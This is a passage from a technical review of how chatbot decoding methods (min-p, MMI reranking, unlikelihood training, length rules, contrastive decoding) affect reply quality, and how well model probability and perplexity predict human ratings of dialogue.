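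These differences are too small to mean much. Top-k with *k* = 1 is the same procedure as greedy search, yet it scored 1.6% better in the same table. Noise or a difference in set-up must explain that gap, and either could explain most of the other differences. How closely a reply matches what a particular person wrote is also only loosely related to how enjoyable the model is to talk to.

### Why a cut-off can work

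Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give a mathematical reason for discarding improbable tokens. Let $p_i$ be the true probability that a person would use token $i$ next, and $q_i$ the model's estimate. Assume the model may underestimate a token, but never gives it less than a fraction $e^{-\delta}$ of its true probability. Since the probabilities add up to one,

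$$q_i = 1-\sum_{j\neq i} q_j \;\leq\; 1-e^{-\delta}\sum_{j\neq i}p_j \;=\; 1-e^{-\delta}(1-p_i)$$

For a token that nobody would use, $p_i$ is zero and the model's estimate is at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, because the good tokens keep most of their probability and leave little for the bad ones. A program that discards every token with an estimate at or below this limit can never draw one that nobody would use.

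For example, if the model always gives a token at least 95% of its true probability, it can't give any impossible token more than 5%. In the "Me" example, a 5% cut-off would keep "too" and "and" and remove the other four words. But in a context with 100 equally good words at 1% each, it would remove all of them. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold always discards some good tokens. They treat methods that change the threshold at every step, such as top-k and nucleus sampling, as guesses about where the model's errors are smaller.

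The theorem is more useful for explaining why truncation can work than for choosing a cut-off, because nobody knows $\delta$ for a real model. If a model underestimated some word's probability by half, the guarantee would hold only with a cut-off of 50%. It is also debatable whether any word has a true probability of zero.

Finlayson and colleagues trace some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck. A model calculates the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can only approximate many distributions. They used the structure of this final calculation to identify tokens whose probability might come from such an error. Their experimental method can discard a token and keep a less probable one, which no threshold can do. In pilot studies, it outperformed the corresponding threshold method when sampling involved little randomness.

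### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p sampling gives better and more varied text than nucleus sampling, especially at high temperatures. Their paper got the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and the organisers chose it for an oral presentation. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the paper's data and came to the opposite conclusion.

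On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice format with four options, the model Mistral 7B scored 24.6% with min-p and 0.5% with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 3. Guessing would score 25%, so min-p preserved the model's ability to give a readable answer but not its knowledge. At a temperature of 0.7, where both methods scored highest, min-p scored 29.2% and nucleus sampling 29.0%. On school maths problems at the same temperature, nucleus sampling was slightly ahead, with 36.1% against 35.2%.

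Schaeffer and colleagues ran the maths test much more thoroughly, with nine sizes and families of model, 31 temperatures and up to six further settings for each method. Trying more settings gives a method an unfair advantage, so they compared each method's best score after equal numbers of attempts. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, as Nguyen and colleagues suggested, min-p scored higher than the others for two of 12 models.

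The human evaluation is more relevant to chatbots. Llama 3 70B wrote short stories at three temperatures, and 54 participants rated sets of three stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues originally reported that min-p scored higher than nucleus sampling in all settings, with a statistically significant difference. The re-analysis found several problems:

- The paper left out a third of the scores, which were for unrestricted sampling.
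- It supported a claim about all settings with a single test on the pooled data.
- The pooled data included a nucleus setting of 0.1, which is close to greedy search and did badly on diversity.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the high-diversity stories, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods at each temperature, once for quality and once for diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better in only one, which compared its quality with that of unrestricted sampling at a temperature of 3. In written comments, more participants preferred unrestricted sampling than preferred min-p.

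Min-p's average was still higher in all 12 comparisons, so the data do not rule out a small advantage. But they cannot establish one, because every participant read the same three stories for each setting, and a method could have scored well because one of its stories happened to be good.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second study with complete stories and more usual nucleus settings. Schaeffer and colleagues read its results as showing that min-p came out ahead only at temperatures where every method scored worse than it did at lower ones. On that reading, a user who wanted the best stories would choose a lower temperature, where min-p had no advantage. A later version of the min-p paper includes the missing scores but maintains that min-p is better in both quality and diversity, and that the second study reinforced this.

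The critics suspect that all the methods perform about equally well when given equal tuning, but they say more research is needed. That would agree with Nadeem and colleagues' results, and mostly with Zhang and colleagues'. Min-p is still a reasonable choice for someone who wants a very high temperature for another reason.

### What sampling cannot add

Whoever runs a model usually fixes these settings in advance. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice as choosing one temperature, top-k and top-p for an entire model or dataset. People who run open models themselves can change all three, and common software for running them, such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, also offers min-p.

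Su and colleagues replaced the fixed temperature with a small additional network that picks one for each token. They trained this network by rewarding correct final answers and left the language model unchanged. On competition maths problems, it raised accuracy on the first attempt by up to 10.2% over the best fixed setting with the same limit on tokens. The improvement required information from outside the model about which answers were right. Standard sampling methods use no such information, and a conversation has no set of correct replies to provide it.

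The replies to "I just got a puppy" show this effect if the program treats each of the four replies as a single token. Unrestricted sampling from the model that copies human frequencies pleased owners 36% of the time, and always sending the most common reply pleased them 20% of the time. Top-k with *k* = 3 removes the warning about shoes, the reply owners like best, and pleases them 33% of the time. Setting *k* = 2 also removes "Dogs smell" and raises the figure to 39%.

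The best setting of *k* here is 2, but nobody could know that without the ratings. No setting can put the warning about shoes ahead of "Dogs smell", because people write "Dogs smell" more often.

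## Rescoring, penalties and length rules that make replies less generic

To rank a rarer reply above a more common one, developers need to score replies on something besides probability or change the model's probabilities. Researchers have found several ways to do this that build in an assumption about what a good reply looks like, rather than asking people to rate replies.

### Replies that fit one message

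Li and colleagues, whose chatbot answered "How old are you?" with "I don't know", changed the score that ranks the replies. For a message $S$ and a reply $T$, they used

$$\text{score}(T) = \log p(T\mid S) - \lambda \log p(T)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the reply given the message. The second subtracts the log-probability of the same reply when the message is unknown, so common phrases lose their advantage. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this correction. When $\lambda$ is 1, the score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the message makes the reply. This quantity is called mutual information, so the method is called maximum mutual information, or MMI.

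Suppose the question "What did you do at the weekend?" makes up one message in 1,000. These invented probabilities show how the ranking can flip:

| | Probability after this question | Probability after any message | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not much" | 4% | 0.2% | −3.22 | −0.11 | 1.13 |
| "We took the kids to the zoo" | 0.08% | 0.0004% | −7.13 | −0.92 | 1.57 |

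The question makes "Not much" 20 times more likely than usual and the zoo reply 200 times more likely. The zoo reply scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63.

The score has an equivalent form. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(T) = \log p(T\mid S) + \log p(S) - \log p(S\mid T)$$

Substituting this into the score gives

$$(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S) + \lambda \log p(S\mid T) - \lambda\log p(S)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so the program can drop it. This leaves a weighted sum of the probability of the reply given the message and the probability of the message given the reply. In the example, 20% of the people who mention taking the kids to the zoo are answering this question, compared with 2% of those who say "Not much". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford doctoral thesis that develops the method further, explains that it is hard to guess what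 a message was about from the reply "I don't know".

Under MMI, a good reply reveals which message it answers. This reasonably describes specificity, but it has little to do with whether anyone would enjoy the reply. "Dogs smell" and "Hide your shoes, mine ate my boots" are both specific to news about a dog, so MMI would promote both. A reply that restated the message would also score well on the second term.

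### Two practical problems

The first form tends to produce ungrammatical text, because subtracting $\log p(T)$ rewards any rare reply, even if it is rare because it is garbled. A $\lambda$ below 1 should prevent this in theory, since the first term should penalise a garbled reply more than the second rewards it, but the two probabilities come from imperfect models. Suppose the dialogue model gives a garbled reply a log-probability of −30 and the other model gives it −40. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, its score is −30 + 36 = 6, ahead of 4.06 for the zoo reply. Both models give the garbled reply a very low probability, but the gap between their estimates raises its score as if it were relevant.

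Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the first few words, because the opening of a reply largely determines the rest and the ungrammatical parts tended to come later. They also added a bonus for length.

The program cannot use the second form to choose each word, because it cannot calculate the probability of the message given the reply until the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore used an ordinary model to generate a long list of candidates, with a beam of 200, and a second model, trained with messages and replies swapped, to help rerank them. The candidates were usually grammatical because the ordinary model had generated them, but the reranking could only choose from this list.

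Candidates from beam search often differ only in punctuation or small changes of wording. *Teaching Machines to Converse* addresses this by ranking the continuations of each partial reply and penalising the lower-ranked ones. If the beam contains "he" and "it", and "is" is the likeliest next word for both, "he has" is penalised for ranking second among the continuations of "he". "It is" can then stay in the beam even if it originally scored lower than "he has".

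### What MMI achieved

On Twitter conversations, both forms gave more varied replies, with more distinct word pairs per generated word. Their replies were also closer to what people had written, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with human replies.

| | BLEU | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, beam search | 4.31 | 0.107 |
| Ordinary model, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.148 |
| MMI, first form | 4.86 | 0.175 |
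| MMI, second form (reranking) | 5.22 | 0.270 |
| Older translation-based system | 3.60 | 0.351 |

One Twitter user wrote that their parents had the song "Touch Too Much" played at their wedding. The ordinary model replied, "I have no idea what you're talking about", and the reranked system asked, "How old are they??"

The BLEU scores are somewhat biased towards MMI, because the researchers chose the test conversations partly for being interesting, which puts dull replies at a disadvantage. On film subtitles, the first form scored a higher BLEU than reranking, 1.74 against 1.44. Li and colleagues suggest that the candidate lists were too dull for reranking to help, since four stock phrases made up 32% of the ordinary model's replies. However, the thesis reports quite different subtitle scores, with reranking ahead by 8.26 to 7.60, so it is unclear which form works better on subtitles.

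For the human evaluation, five judges compared each pair of replies to 1,000 Twitter messages. Reranking gained an average of 0.11 over beam search and 0.08 over greedy search, where zero would mean no preference. Both differences were statistically significant but fairly small. The judges were also told to prefer the more specific reply, so the result is stronger evidence that MMI makes replies more specific than that people would rather talk to the resulting bot. The judges preferred reranking to the translation-based system by 0.29 even though that system's replies were more varied, so variety alone did not determine their preferences.

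Baheti, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints*, rebuilt the MMI reranking method and tested it on 1,000 exchanges from film scripts. Crowdworkers agreed that its replies were plausible in 46% of judgements and that they added new information in 43%, compared with 57% and 64% for the real lines. The reranked replies were also shorter, averaging 6.0 words against 13.5. The study did not include the ordinary model without reranking, so we cannot tell how much MMI helped. When Baheti and colleagues added a bonus for replies whose topic and meaning resembled the message's, the share judged to add new information rose to 53%, with no significant change in plausibility.

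### Training a model to avoid repetition

MMI leaves the trained model as it is. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that the model itself needs to change because it gives repeated text and common words too much probability. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}_t}\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

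The first term is the likelihood loss on the correct token $x_t$. In the second term, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is a list of unwanted tokens and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 1% adds 0.01 to the sum, one with 50% adds 0.69, and one with 90% adds 2.30. Training therefore penalises unwanted tokens most when the model gives them a high probability.

Welleck and colleagues chose which tokens to penalise in two ways. During ordinary training, they penalised every token that had already appeared in the text, except the one that really came next. This discourages common words as well as repetition, since common words have usually appeared already. In a second stage, which took only 1,500 updates, the model wrote 100-token continuations, and they penalised tokens in any repeated four-word sequence.

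A model trained this way is no longer trained to match how often people use each word. Suppose that at some point in a text, people repeat a certain earlier word half the time, and it is the only word on the list. With $\alpha$ at 1, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that word a probability of one-third. The developers accept slightly worse predictions of human text in return for better output when the program searches for probable text.

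On Wikipedia articles, training with both kinds of penalty reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy search's continuations to 5.8%, from 44% with ordinary training. The share in human text was 0.6%. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 25.6 to 26.7. With beam search, repetition fell even more, from 52% to 1.3%.

The paper's case that the likelihood objective is at fault is less convincing. Part of the evidence is that the model's top prediction repeated one of the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the real next word did so only 49% of the time. But even a perfect model's top predictions would be less varied than real text, as in the coin example.

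Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. When both models used beam search, they preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary model 82% of the time, but this was a fairly easy comparison to win because the ordinary model repeated itself so often. The new model won 59% of the time against the ordinary model with nucleus sampling, and 60% against beam search with a simple ban on repeated four-word sequences, but neither result was statistically significant. In the same two tests, a smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model 83% and 74% of the time, and both results were significant.

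### The same penalty in conversation

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted the penalty to dialogue by changing which tokens it applied to. One version penalised phrases copied from earlier in the conversation, and another penalised words the model used more often than people do. A group of very common words made up 49% of the ordinary model's output, compared with 40% of human usage. A strong penalty brought the model's share down to 40%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. People who compared whole conversations significantly preferred bots trained with the word penalty to the ordinary one.

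The researchers also applied the penalty to contradictions, which they took from a collection of sentence pairs that people had helped to label. In one example, a speaker has said that they do not like running. Under the ordinary model, the contradiction "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and the consistent line "I despise running" had one of 29.9, where lower means easier to predict. After training, the perplexities were 227 for the contradiction and 9.4 for the consistent line. The penalty can therefore reduce faults other than repetition, but it needs examples of each fault that the developers want to remove.

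Roller and colleagues tried unlikelihood training on BlenderBot, penalising phrases that the bot used more often than people. In 100 conversations, the ordinary bot used "Do you have" 110 times and the new one used it 60 times, while people used it six times in a similar amount of conversation. Yet raters preferred the new bot to the ordinary one only 54% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In comparisons with Meena, 64% of raters found the new bot more engaging, against 75% for the ordinary bot, but 70% thought the new bot sounded more human, against 65% for the ordinary bot.

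Roller and colleagues think their test was too short to reveal the benefit. Someone who reads one conversation of 14 turns won't notice that the bot asks everyone about their hobbies. This is plausible, but they did not test it with longer or repeated conversations. The result may also be weak because both bots already used rules against repetition and short replies, so the penalty had less to fix.

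### Forcing longer replies

The simplest of these rules, a minimum reply length, was also the most effective. BlenderBot's beam search replies averaged 9.5 tokens, while people talking to each other averaged 18. Roller and colleagues prevented the program from producing the end marker until a reply reached the minimum. The bot could still begin with "I don't know", but it had to add something.

To compare settings cheaply, they had each version of the bot talk to itself, then showed raters pairs of these conversations and again asked which speaker they would rather talk to. Each row compares a length rule with ordinary beam search, using about 140 judgements.

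| Minimum length | Preferred the length rule | Preferred no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| 10 tokens | 68% | 32% |
| 20 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| 40 tokens | 82% | 18% |
| Predicted for each reply (5 to 20) | 69% | 31% |
| Predicted for each reply (10 to 40) | 81% | 19% |

Every result except the first was significant. In the last two rows, a separate model predicted the length of a person's reply and set the minimum to match. This made lengths vary more naturally but didn't raise the score, so the researchers kept the fixed minimum of 20.

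Many good replies are shorter than the minimum length the rule sets, and Roller and colleagues warn that a bot whose replies are too long seems to waffle and not listen. The minimum still worked, probably because the bot's usual replies were much shorter than people's. The right minimum also depends on people's judgements, even though the rule uses none when the bot is running.

Raters may have rewarded length itself. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared several ways of collecting ratings and found that showing two whole conversations together works best for detecting patterns such as average reply length. Roller and colleagues used this kind of test, so the 83% may partly reflect how visible the difference in length was. People who chatted with the bot themselves wrote longer messages when the rule was on, averaging 16.3 tokens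 instead of 11.3. That could mean they were more interested, but people also tend to match the length of their partner's messages.

### Does search have to be dull?

With the minimum length in place, Roller and colleagues compared a beam of 10 with other ways of choosing replies.

| Alternative | Preferred the alternative | Preferred a beam of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 1 (greedy search) | 45% | 55% |
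| Beam of 30 | 42% | 58% |
| Top-k sampling (*k* = 40) | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 20 samples by probability | 52% | 48% |

None of these differences was significant. With about 140 judgements per comparison, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points, so the comparisons could have missed a modest advantage for any method. Still, the results conflict with earlier findings, including those for Meena, that beam search is clearly worse than sampling for open-ended text. Top-k sampling had no clear advantage here, which suggests that search does not inevitably produce dull conversation.

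Search probably produced dull replies largely because it favoured short ones. This fits the translation experiments, where the most probable output was usually good once researchers set its length. A minimum length rules out "Not much", so search selects the most probable of the longer replies.

However, the longer replies were still generic in that they repeated phrases across conversations. "Have any hobbies" came up 34 times in the bot's 100 conversations and never in the human ones. Search can evidently produce a conversation that a rater finds engaging, but it may give everybody much the same one.

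The length rule also changed how different kinds of model compared. In the self-chat test without the rule, a system that picked from human-written replies beat a small generative model by 67% to 33%. In conversations with people, the generative model used the rule and won by 71% to 29%. The two tests differed in other ways too, but a researcher who saw only the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which kind of system was more promising.

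### Equal perplexity, different ratings

Beam width and minimum length don't affect perplexity, but they can have a large effect on ratings. With ordinary beam search, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot tied with Meena 50% to 50% on engagement. With the 20-token minimum and the rules against repeated phrases, the same model won 75% to 25%. *LEGOEval* (2021), which introduced a toolkit for this kind of evaluation, repeated the comparison with 114 judgements and got 72% to 28%.

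Lower perplexity did not guarantee a better rating either. The 9.4-billion-parameter model predicted human conversation better than the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but it beat Meena by a smaller margin, 67% to 33%. In a direct comparison, 56% of raters found the smaller model more engaging. Roller and colleagues had no explanation for this.

### What survives in current systems

Roller and colleagues tested their rules with beam search, which conversational systems have largely abandoned. The rules are still available in software such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, which let users set a minimum length or a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. A repetition penalty resembles unlikelihood training but acts only during generation, so it requires no training. However, it penalises necessary repetitions, such as a person's name, as well as tedious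 ones.

The idea behind MMI survives in a more general form, contrastive decoding. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, compare a large model, called the expert, with a small one, called the amateur. The program looks for tokens with a high value of

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

The small "amateur" model is more prone to repetition and other faults, so subtracting its log-probabilities from the larger model's should reduce those faults. The method favours continuations to which the larger model assigns a much higher probability than the amateur does. It becomes MMI if both are the same model but the amateur is given less of the conversation. If the amateur instead counts the phrases used so far, the method discourages repeated phrases.

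Like MMI, contrastive decoding can favour absurd text. In one example, "NetMessage" scored highest although it made no sense in context, because the expert's probability for it, three in a billion, was still tens of thousands of times higher than the amateur's. The method therefore allows only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top choice, which is the same cut-off rule as min-p sampling. When one token has nearly all of the expert's probability, as "orn" does after "unic", only that token is left and the contrast has no effect.

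In tests on Wikipedia, news and stories, raters judged the continuation from contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as the one from nucleus sampling. Contrastive decoding produced slightly less varied text, and none of the tests used conversations.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends contrastive decoding for reducing repetition and generic phrasing. The drawbacks it lists are the overhead of running two models and the need to choose the amateur model and the cut-off carefully. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) tries to reduce that overhead, using pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models.

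Much recent work uses contrastive decoding for other purposes. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) applies it to toxic language. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) examines methods for models that answer questions about sound. One of these methods is close to the original MMI formula, with a recording in place of the message, and discourages answers that the model would have given without the recording. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses an assistant as the expert and the same model before assistant training as the amateur. The resulting text becomes training data for other models, so they can learn from the contrast without two models having to run for every reply.

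## How well probability predicts human ratings of dialogue

Some researchers compare models to see whether those that predict human conversation better also produce replies that people rate higher. Others compare replies from a single model to see whether people prefer the more probable ones. These comparisons can give different answers, as the puppy example shows. The model that copies the frequencies of the puppy replies is the best possible predictor, yet its most probable reply, "That's nice", pleases only 20% of owners.

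The term "perplexity" adds to the confusion because researchers calculate it on both human replies, to measure how well a model predicts people, and the model's own replies, to measure how predictable its output is. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), which concerns models that imitate users, reports both figures. It notes that a model can have low perplexity on its own text and high perplexity on people's, which makes it consistent with itself but a poor match for real users.

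### Better predictors among versions of Meena

In the best-known comparison of models, Adiwardana and colleagues rated their chatbot Meena by its Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Crowd workers first decide whether a reply makes complete sense in its context. If it does, they decide whether it is specific to that context; if not, it counts as unspecific. SSA is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

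GenericBot, a trivial bot that answered only "I don't know" or "ok", illustrates why the researchers included specificity. Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, giving it an SSA of 35%, against 51% for DialoGPT. GenericBot also shows that a bot can make sense most of the time without being able to predict human conversation. It gives every other reply a probability of zero, so its perplexity on real conversations would be infinite.

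The researchers trained versions of Meena that differed in design, size and length of training, and chose replies from each in the same way. They tested the versions on 1,477 fixed conversations of one to three turns, and in live chats of 14 to 28 turns on any topic the crowd workers chose.

Versions with lower perplexity on human conversation scored higher. In the live chats, a linear fit on perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions (R² = 0.93). On the fixed conversations, R² was 0.94. Sensibleness and specificity each improved as perplexity fell, so the better predictors became more coherent without becoming duller.

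The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an SSA of 72% in live chats. The full version of Meena, with a better method for choosing replies and some filters, reached 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%. The table gives the live-chat results for people and the other chatbots the researchers tested.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% |
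| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% |

Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that a model with low enough perplexity could match the human score, though they say it is unclear whether the trend would continue. Perplexity also cannot fall below a floor set by how unpredictable people are, and nobody knows where that floor is for social media conversations. If it were 9, for example, there would be little room to lower perplexity further.

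The correlation is strong evidence that perplexity predicts human ratings across versions of one chatbot trained on the same data and using the same decoding method, but much weaker evidence that it does so across chatbots in general. Some versions had trained for less time than others, and a barely trained model predicts badly and produces nonsense, so a wide range of models will almost inevitably show some correlation. Small differences between good models are harder to interpret. The BlenderBot tests showed that two systems with the same perplexity can get very different ratings, and that a system that predicts better can be rated lower.

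### The likelihood trap

Zhang and colleagues chose 100 continuations with a wide range of probabilities, all generated by the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The raters had to pass a test first, and only about a quarter of the 550 candidates did.

Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a sentence about a phone menu that tries to divert callers to email:

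| Log-probability | Continuation |
|---|---|
| −229 | Garbled names and strings of letters |
| −86 | A reasonable sentence about the company's excuses |
| −23 | A repetition of the opening sentence |

Every continuation had 30 tokens, so the turning point corresponds to an average log-probability of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of about 7. Holtzman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.4 for human text under essentially the same model. The best-rated continuations were therefore somewhat more predictable than typical human text, but much less predictable than the output of greedy or beam search, which had a perplexity of about 1.5. This roughly fits Meister and colleagues' proposal that good text carries about as much information as human text usually does.

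The fall in ratings at high probability matters more for search than for sampling. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of random samples were more probable than the turning point, so random sampling would almost never produce a response in the range where ratings fall. Search methods look for the most probable responses, which lie in that range. The turning point probably varies by prompt, since the same cut-off would have excluded nearly half of all samples for some other prompts.

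The exact position of the turning point is uncertain because each point on the graph averages the ratings of only five continuations, and raters often disagreed. More importantly for chatbots, Zhang and colleagues used the openings of news articles rather than conversations, and the fixed length ruled out short replies. The most probable continuations were bad because they repeated themselves, but a reply like "That's nice" is fluent, makes sense and isn't repetitive. A dialogue model could therefore have a different curve, or one that peaks at a different place for coherence than for interest.

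### Picking the most probable of 20 samples

Meena's decoding method, sample-and-rank, makes moderate use of probability. It samples *N* complete replies and sends the one with the highest probability. This is ordinary sampling when *N* is 1, and it becomes a search for the most probable reply as *N* grows.

The invented weekend replies show how quickly this happens. "Not much" has a probability of 4%, more than any other reply, so the program sends it whenever it appears among the samples. The chance of that is

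$$1 - 0.96^{N}$$

which is 4% for one sample, 56% for 20 and almost 100% for 400. Even 20 samples would make this chatbot say "Not much" more than half the time.

Adiwardana and colleagues tried 1, 20 and 400 samples on their fixed conversations. Going from 1 sample to 20 raised SSA by about 10 points, more than the gap between the full version of Meena and people. Going from 20 to 400 made replies less sensible and added little specificity. More probable replies were therefore better up to a point in dialogue too, as in the likelihood trap.

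Using 400 samples mainly harmed sensibleness, whereas the weekend example suggests that replies would be sensible but dull. A likely reason is that Meena's most probable replies were not always sensible. For example, most of its near-duplicate beam search answers about the ocean were variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it", which a rater could easily mark as a contradiction.

The improvement from choosing the most probable of 20 samples also depends on what it is compared with. A single unrestricted sample has a fair chance of containing an odd word, and ranking by probability removes many such replies. The BlenderBot team used the same method with a minimum reply length and found no significant difference from beam search.

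Adiwardana and colleagues drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.88 for their main results. Switching to top-k sampling with *k* = 40 and a temperature of 1, still with 20 samples, raised SSA from 72% to 74%. This gain is small, since repeated live tests of the same model varied by about one point. A rule against repeating earlier turns raised the score from 74% to 79%.

About a third of live conversations with the earlier version contained such repetition. In one particularly bad case, a user asked Meena about travel and then accused it of lying. Meena's last four replies were all versions of "I'd love to go to Japan too." Ranking by probability doesn't prevent repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared can become more probable.

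### Search methods rated in live chat

In *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, Kulikov and Miller (2018) had people chat with a model that generated its replies with one of three search methods. They trained the model on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between crowdworkers playing assigned characters. The methods were greedy search, beam search with a beam of five, and iterative beam search, which runs several beam searches and keeps each one away from replies that earlier runs have explored.

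The researchers collected about 50 conversations for each method, and about 50 between two people. Raters scored each conversation from 1 to 4 and marked individual exchanges as good or bad. Some raters were much more generous than others, so the researchers used a statistical model to correct for these differences.

| | Average log-probability of replies | Corrected rating | Bad exchanges (corrected) |
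|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | −9.66 | 2.30 | 54% |
| Beam search | −7.26 | 2.70 | 27% |
| Iterative beam search | −5.95 | 2.67 | 32% |
| People | −42.95 | 3.37 | 4% |

Beam search found more probable replies than greedy search and got better ratings. Iterative beam search found even more probable ones, but its ratings were no better.

Kulikov and Miller attribute beam search's advantage over greedy search entirely to the search algorithm. But both kinds of beam search also adjusted scores for length and discarded replies that repeated a phrase. Greedy search had no such rules, and in one conversation it produced "I love hiking, I love hiking, I love hiking." Some of the improvement may therefore come from blocking repetition rather than finding more probable replies.

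People's replies were by far the least probable and the best rated. Kulikov and Miller see this as a sign that the model needs to improve, but most of the gap in probability is what one would expect from a longer reply with ordinary words. The model had a perplexity of 24.8 on unseen conversations, or an average log-probability of −3.2 per token. A 13-token reply of average predictability would therefore have a log-probability of about −42.

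The experiment also shows why choosing by probability limits the benefit of a wider search. In one turn, 12 of the 15 candidates from ordinary beam search began with "do you like animals", followed by remarks about beaches or monkeys. Iterative beam search produced a much more varied list, including questions about food, hobbies and hair colour. But the program still sent the most probable candidate, so its final replies were hardly more varied than those from ordinary beam search.

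### Enjoyable and human-like conversation

How well probability predicts ratings also depends on what raters judge. *What makes a good conversation?* asked people how much they enjoyed talking to a chatbot, whether they thought it was a bot or a human, and how often it made sense. Answers ran from 1 to 4, with 4 the best. All the bots in the table used the same PersonaChat data.

| | Enjoyment | Seemed human | Made sense |
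|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 2.31 | 1.78 | 3.33 |
| Beam search (beam of 20) | 2.35 | 1.81 | 3.40 |
| Beam search, less repetition | 2.89 | 2.50 | 3.68 |
| Beam search, less repetition, more questions | 3.07 | 2.42 | 3.53 |
| People | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.84 |

The ordinary beam search bot usually made sense, but people didn't enjoy talking to it much. Its worst fault was repeating itself across turns. About 47% of its word pairs had already appeared in its own earlier messages, compared with 5% for people. A score based on the probability of a single reply cannot measure this repetition.

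The bot that repeated itself less and asked more questions closed 75% of the gap in enjoyment between ordinary beam search and people, but only 38% of the gap in seeming human. Asking more questions made the bot slightly more enjoyable without making it seem more human. A measure of human-likeness, such as how well a model predicts what people say, is therefore a risky substitute for a measure of enjoyment. However, the task was to get to know a stranger, which favours a bot that asks questions.

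The researchers also made the bot more specific by raising the scores of rare words. When raters judged one conversation at a time, this did not clearly make the bot more interesting. When raters compared it side by side with the bot that only controlled repetition, in about 300 judgements, the more specific bot won 75.5% of the time, and an even more specific one won 84.1%. Rarer words made the bot more interesting but somewhat less fluent and sensible, so the change would have looked like a mistake if the researchers had asked only whether replies made sense.

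XiaoIce is the most extreme case of a popular chatbot with low scores. Its SSA of 31% was lower than GenericBot's 35%, although GenericBot was tested on fixed conversations, which are easier. Volunteers who chatted with XiaoIce said that its replies showed empathy and personality, and that even the generic ones had a sense of fun. SSA does not measure these qualities. XiaoIce was also at a disadvantage because most volunteers shared one account, which interfered with the profile it builds of each user.

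Adiwardana and colleagues found that SSA closely tracked how often people called a chatbot's replies human-like, with an R² of 0.96 across chatbots. They did not ask whether people enjoyed the conversation. Their results therefore support using perplexity to compare how sensible and specific similar models are, but do not show whether it predicts how much people will like them.

### Preference-trained models

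Preference training uses pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one they rejected, so it might be expected to align probability with ratings. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one.

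Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On one set of human preferences, four models with about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly. This is worse than chance, partly because people tend to prefer longer replies, which have lower probabilities. Using the average log-probability per token, the models ranked 53% to 54% of pairs correctly.

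Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the model's starting point. They concentrate on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a common method that trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. Let $c$ be how much higher the rejected reply's log-probability was than the preferred reply's before training. Let $m$ be how much higher the preferred reply's log-probability is now. The loss on that pair is

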